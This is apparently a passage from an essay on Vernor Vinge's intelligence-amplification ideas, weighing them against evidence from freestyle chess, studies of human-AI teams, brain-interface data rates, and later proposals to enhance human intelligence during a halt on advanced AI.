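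Vinge also offered what he called a conjectural precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. This is an odd precedent for anyone who wants humans to stay important, because in Cairns-Smith's theory the adjunct eventually replaced the crystals.

Vinge did not want to replace AI research with IA. He wrote that he was not proposing that AI research be "ignored or less funded", and expected each field to help the other. He wanted people to recognise that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI, and potentially as wild. His list of projects included:

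- **Joint problem solving:** people and computers would share problems normally left to machines, with displays that let the human partner use intuition.
- **Art:** artists and computers would merge their abilities more closely than when an artist uses a labour-saving tool.
- **Chess:** tournaments would admit teams of humans and computers.
- **Mobile access:** people would reach computers and networks without having to sit in front of a machine.
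- **Symmetrical decision support:** the user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Vinge thought existing systems were too much like oracles.
- **Networked groups:** software would make a human team more effective than its members, and designers would treat the team as a "combination organism".
- **The Internet:** people would use the worldwide network as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge thought this project was advancing fastest and might reach the Singularity before anything else.
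- **Neural interfaces:** engineers would connect computers directly to nerves and brains.

### Vinge's doubts about safety

People often say that Vinge recommended IA as the safe alternative to AI. A mild form of this reading appeared at the symposium. In a workshop with Vinge, the sculptor Rob Fisher described using powerful computers to design his work. The notes NASA printed call this an example of the human–machine theme, which Vinge had presented as "an amenable approach" to the Singularity.

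Vinge wrote that he had hoped his discussion of intelligence amplification (IA) would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", since IA would let people take part in the change. Looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. He added that some of them were a little scary on their face.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge agreed that this was a danger, because millions of years of evolution have led humans to see competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might no longer be necessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises, but an amplified human would still have the old instincts. He suggested that a creature built from scratch might be much more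 benign than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon".

Vinge noted that even an egalitarian outcome, in which the Internet wakes up along with all mankind and everyone shares the benefits, can look like a nightmare, and he cited a novel by Michael Swanwick. His last doubt was that minds merged through fast connections might lose the separate selves that people want to preserve.

The common summary is half right. Vinge recommended work on IA and plainly found it attractive, but he did not say that it was safe. He said that a built mind "might possibly" be more benign, but not that IA was more dangerous than AI. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he still listed IA as one of several possible paths, alongside AI and an Internet that comes to life.

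The argument about fang and talon leaves out that evolution also gave people affection for their children, loyalty to friends and some dislike of cruelty. A mind built from scratch would have neither the aggression nor the kindness unless its builders managed to put them there. People also know roughly how good and how bad humans can be from thousands of years of examples, but a built mind could be much better or much worse. Someone who mainly fears tyranny may therefore prefer Vinge's new creature, while someone who mainly fears indifference to human life has a reason to start with a human.

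### Human–computer chess

Chess was the clearest test of Vinge's idea, because games have winners and players' strength is easy to measure. In 1993 chess programs could already beat almost everyone, and Vinge asked how a human might use that power "to get something even better".

In June 1998 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer during the games. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers about a month earlier. The computers seem to have protected both players from tactical mistakes, which removed one of Kasparov's advantages. But because both players had a computer, the match could not show whether a human with a computer played better than the computer alone.

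The freestyle tournament of 2005 came closer to answering this, because it let people and computers enter in any combination. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers, defeating teams that included strong grandmasters. It listed their ratings in the American system as 1685 and 1398, respectively. The winners' own account, *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, gives Stephen's rating as 1381. Without computers, a grandmaster rated 2500 on the same scale would beat Cramton almost every time.

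The tournament also included Hydra, a chess computer with special hardware, in versions with 16 and 32 processors. Neither version reached the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). ChessBase concluded in *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* that vastly superior hardware did not guarantee a place in the finals.

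This was the result Vinge had hoped for. Two weak players had found a way of working with ordinary computers that let them beat both better players and better machines. Kasparov later concluded that how people and machines work together could matter more than the strength of either. One tournament is limited evidence for that, since luck plays a large part in short knockout matches.

The machines soon did better. ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* describes how a team using Hydra won the second event by holding off a human–computer team in the last round. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reported that by June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own had come first among 112 participants in the stage before the finals. Mixed teams still did well across the whole series, which ended in 2008, so humans were still contributing,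 though less than before.

Chess engines have improved since then, and no human can now compete with the best of them. A person who overrules a strong engine during a normal game will usually choose a worse move. People may still help slightly by choosing openings or deciding which positions an engine should examine for longer. Correspondence chess allows such help and gives players days to think about each move, but nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws, so it is hard to show that a human adds anything.

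According to NASA's transcript of the symposium panel, the moderator, Geoffrey Landis, suggested that computers would be most useful as "intelligent enhancers" that do what people do badly while people do the rest. Krueger replied, "That may be an intermediate stage", and Moravec agreed.

Krueger also described how that stage might end. He discussed a program by Karl Sims, whose work Vinge had praised as an example of symbiosis in art. The program generated images, a person chose the appealing ones, and the program used those choices to produce more. Krueger thought it would be fairly easy to add a model of the person's judgement, so that the computer could select for beauty by itself. Developers now train AI systems on human ratings in much this way. The choices a person makes in such a partnership can therefore be used to train a machine to choose without that person.

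### Studies of human–AI teams

Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments on ordinary work, measuring two outcomes that Vinge's idea tends not to distinguish. They call it human augmentation when a human-AI team does better than the human would alone, and synergy when the team does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is enough for IA to make people more capable, but IA needs synergy to be a way of staying ahead of AI.

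The largest review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever partner, human or AI, did better alone. An earlier review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found the same pattern in almost entirely different experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI.

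| | 2026 review | 2024 review |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 420 | 74 |
| Team compared with the human alone | +0.53 | +0.64 |
| Team compared with the better partner alone | −0.35 | −0.23 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 171 | 370 |

The comparisons use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.35 means that a randomly chosen team result would beat a randomly chosen result from the better partner about 40% of the time. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan after the earlier review that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

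The 2024 review suggests why teams fall short. Teams outperformed both the human and the AI working alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. That person has to know when to trust the AI, and someone who is worse at the task is probably also worse at judging this.

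One set of experiments from the review used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI.

The difficulty grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 990 right. A human checker corrects eight of the ten mistakes but also overrules 22 correct answers. The team then gets 976 right, 14 fewer than the AI alone. On yes-or-no questions, the checker helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the checker overrules it. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the checker needs very good judgement about when to overrule it.

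The reviews do not rule out that some teams of people and AI could do better. The 2026 review found better results when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task, which is close to what Vinge proposed. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helps.

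*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a counter-example from an experiment on how much stock to order. A conventional algorithm made a recommendation, a language model revised it, and a person made the final decision. Averaged over three versions of the problem, these teams scored 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the two alternatives that left out either the person or the language model. The gain of about 10% was very unlikely to be due to chance. So synergy is possible with recent AI, even though the average result is a loss.

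Both reviews cover only what researchers chose to test. The 2026 review's comparison with the better partner uses only 54 experiments, and the loss falls from 0.35 to 0.20 when the reviewers leave out the most unusual ones. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and extraction for that review, and the reviewers checked only small samples of this work, so some errors may remain. Comparing with the better partner also requires a score for each partner working alone, so it leaves out tasks that one of them could not do alone, where a partnership might matter most.

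The evidence supports Vinge's claim that computers can amplify people, but gives little support to the hope that amplified people will keep up with unaided machines. There may still be legal, ethical and safety reasons to keep people in the team, as Vaccaro and colleagues mention. Human supervision may be worth some loss of accuracy if the person can stop a disaster.

### Networks and brain interfaces

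Several of the other projects Vinge proposed succeeded and are now so ordinary that few people think of them as amplification. Phones let people reach computers from almost anywhere. Large groups of strangers write encyclopedias and software over the Internet. People also guide AI programs in ordinary conversation, which is fairly close to his symmetrical decision support. None of this has made any group superhuman in Vinge's sense.

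The Internet has probably done more for AI than for IA. Vinge admired the "group mind" of Usenet, an early discussion network, and thought that contemporary computer systems would collapse under their own complexity without its help. People later put an enormous amount of writing online, which developers used to train AI systems. Vinge had expected progress in IA to help AI, but not that IA's most popular project would supply the training data.

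Neural interfaces have developed more slowly. Vinge thought simple links into the brain might be feasible at low data rates, because people could learn to use a connection even if surgeons did not place it precisely. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to work through menus.

This was a higher rate than patients needed. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit a letter, so a person speaking 150 words a minute conveys roughly 15 bits a second. In 2023 researchers at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, or about six bits a second. This was far faster than earlier devices, although the system got nearly a quarter of the words wrong when it used a large vocabulary.

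In 2024 Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. These interfaces can transform the lives of people who cannot speak or move, but they restore ordinary abilities rather than exceed them. In 2025 another company, Paradromics, claimed to have extracted more than 200 bits a second from the brains of sheep by working out which sounds they were hearing. The claimed rate exceeds Vinge's figure, but the test was of the equipment and does not show how quickly a person could deliberately send information.

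Vinge estimated that a connection sending information into the brain through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, and said it would need "an enormous web of electrodes" placed very precisely. In a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant with 378 pixels restored some reading ability to blind patients. If each pixel could switch on or off thirty times a second, the implant would carry about 11,000 bits a second, roughly 1% of Vinge's estimate.

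A connection carrying a million bits a second would not by itself make a sighted person more intelligent, because healthy eyes already deliver that much. A fast reader takes in perhaps 50 bits of text a second by Shannon's measure, however good the screen, because the limit is in how the brain processes the information. Vinge saw part of this problem, since he thought adding a fast connection would be far harder than taking over an existing one. He suggested installing the connection while the brain was still forming and proposed experiments on animal embryos, though he did not expect the experiments to amplify intelligence in their first years.

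### Enhancement as a safety plan

Some writers on AI risk have returned to amplification with a different purpose. They want people to become intelligent enough to work out how to make AI safe before anyone builds a superhuman machine.

Yudkowsky changed his mind most completely. In 1998 he thought AI was safer than amplification. By 2023 he was saying in interviews that people should shut down the development of advanced AI and work on making humans smarter. In their 2025 book, he and Soares call first for an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence. They suggest enhancing human intelligence in the meantime, so that more capable researchers might succeed where they think present ones would fail.

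In December 2023 two contributors to the online forum LessWrong, writing as GeneSmith and kman, proposed editing large numbers of genes in adult brains. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked at MIRI, compared ways of producing many people of exceptional ability, including brain interfaces and gene editing. He favoured methods that act on embryos or on the cells that produce them.

The simplest of these methods is embryo selection, in which parents create several embryos by IVF and choose the one with the best genetic prediction. The expected gain over an average embryo is roughly

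gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

where *s* is how much the embryos differ in the inherited part of the trait, *r* is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1, and *m* depends on the number of embryos. In 2014 Bostrom and Carl Shulman took *s* as 7.5 IQ points. With ten embryos, *m* is about 1.54, so perfect prediction would give 11.5 points. A 2019 study estimated that the predictors then available would yield only about 2.5 points.

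A gain of a few IQ points would not produce people who can solve problems that no one alive today can solve. The more ambitious plans therefore depend on making many genetic changes at once or on several rounds of selection in the laboratory. Nobody has shown that either method can safely raise human intelligence.

### Speed, inequality and altered values

Even a method that worked would be slow. A child conceived in 2026 would be 25 in 2051, more than twenty years after the end of Vinge's forecast window. Supporters answer that a halt would provide the time, and that enhancing adults would be quicker. But enhancing adults is less certain to work, because an adult brain has already developed and doctors would have to reach a large share of its cells.

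The objection about inequality came up at the 1993 workshop, where participants discussed whether networks might divide society into people with information and people without it. According to NASA's notes, Vinge and another participant answered that public access was growing, and mentioned a free community network in Cleveland. That answer has held up fairly well for computer tools, which billions of people now have. Biological enhancement might also become cheap, and governments could pay for it. But an advantage that parents buy before a child is born lasts for the child's whole life, so even a one-generation delay in access would matter.

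The safety plan adds another difficulty because it deliberately creates an elite. If only enhanced researchers can understand how to make AI safe, everyone else will have to take their word for it. This is a milder version of the problem facing the keepers of Vinge's confined mind, who want its advice but cannot judge it.

Supporters can answer that the enhanced researchers would be human, would live among the people they advised and would probably die with them if their advice was wrong. They would also differ from one another and could check each other's work. These are real advantages over a machine with unknown goals, but they would not help much if the whole group came to share a mistake or an interest in its own power.

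The remaining worry is that changing the brain may change what a person cares about. Genes that affect intelligence may also affect temperament, and a person who thinks very differently may stop caring about ordinary concerns. Enhancing people in small steps reduces this risk, because people can see how one group turns out before enhancing the next. For children, however, each step takes decades, which strengthens the objection that enhancement is too slow.

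Enhancement within the existing human range should alter values less, since very intelligent people already exist and are recognisably human. But they are not reliably wise, and they can remain aggressive. Von Neumann, who was among the cleverest people of his century, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union around 1950.

### Whether the plan needs a halt

Vinge wanted IA and AI to advance together and help each other, so his proposal did not need a halt to AI development. The recent plan needs IA to come first. If AI development continues at close to its present speed, superhuman machines may well arrive before the first enhanced children finish school. Some enhanced people might also choose to build more powerful AI, which would bring the danger closer.

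The plan could work without an agreed halt if AI development stalled for technical reasons, or if somebody found a quick, safe way to enhance adults. Governments cannot count on either. Working in teams with AI is faster than both, but it cannot replace a halt because it improves by using the systems that a halt would restrict.

Vinge thought that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got the machines first. If he was right, enhancement can at best compete with machine research, and it will probably progress more slowly. His argument would also apply to enhancement, because a government that expected cleverer scientists to give it a military advantage would have a reason to hurry the research and take risks with the people involved.

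Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agreement is possible if leaders come to believe that superintelligence would kill them too. Large concentrations of AI chips are also easy to spot, which would help inspectors. But this advantage might not last as long as enhancement takes. If researchers halved the computing power needed every year, a system that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about six after fourteen years. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to limit anyone outside supervision to as few as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and to stop the research as well, though research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

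A shorter delay would still have some value because people could use it to study the AI systems they already have, but it would do little for a plan that depends on children not yet born. OpenAI's completed pause in the summer of 2026 lasted two weeks, while this plan would require every developer in the world to stop for about twenty-five years.
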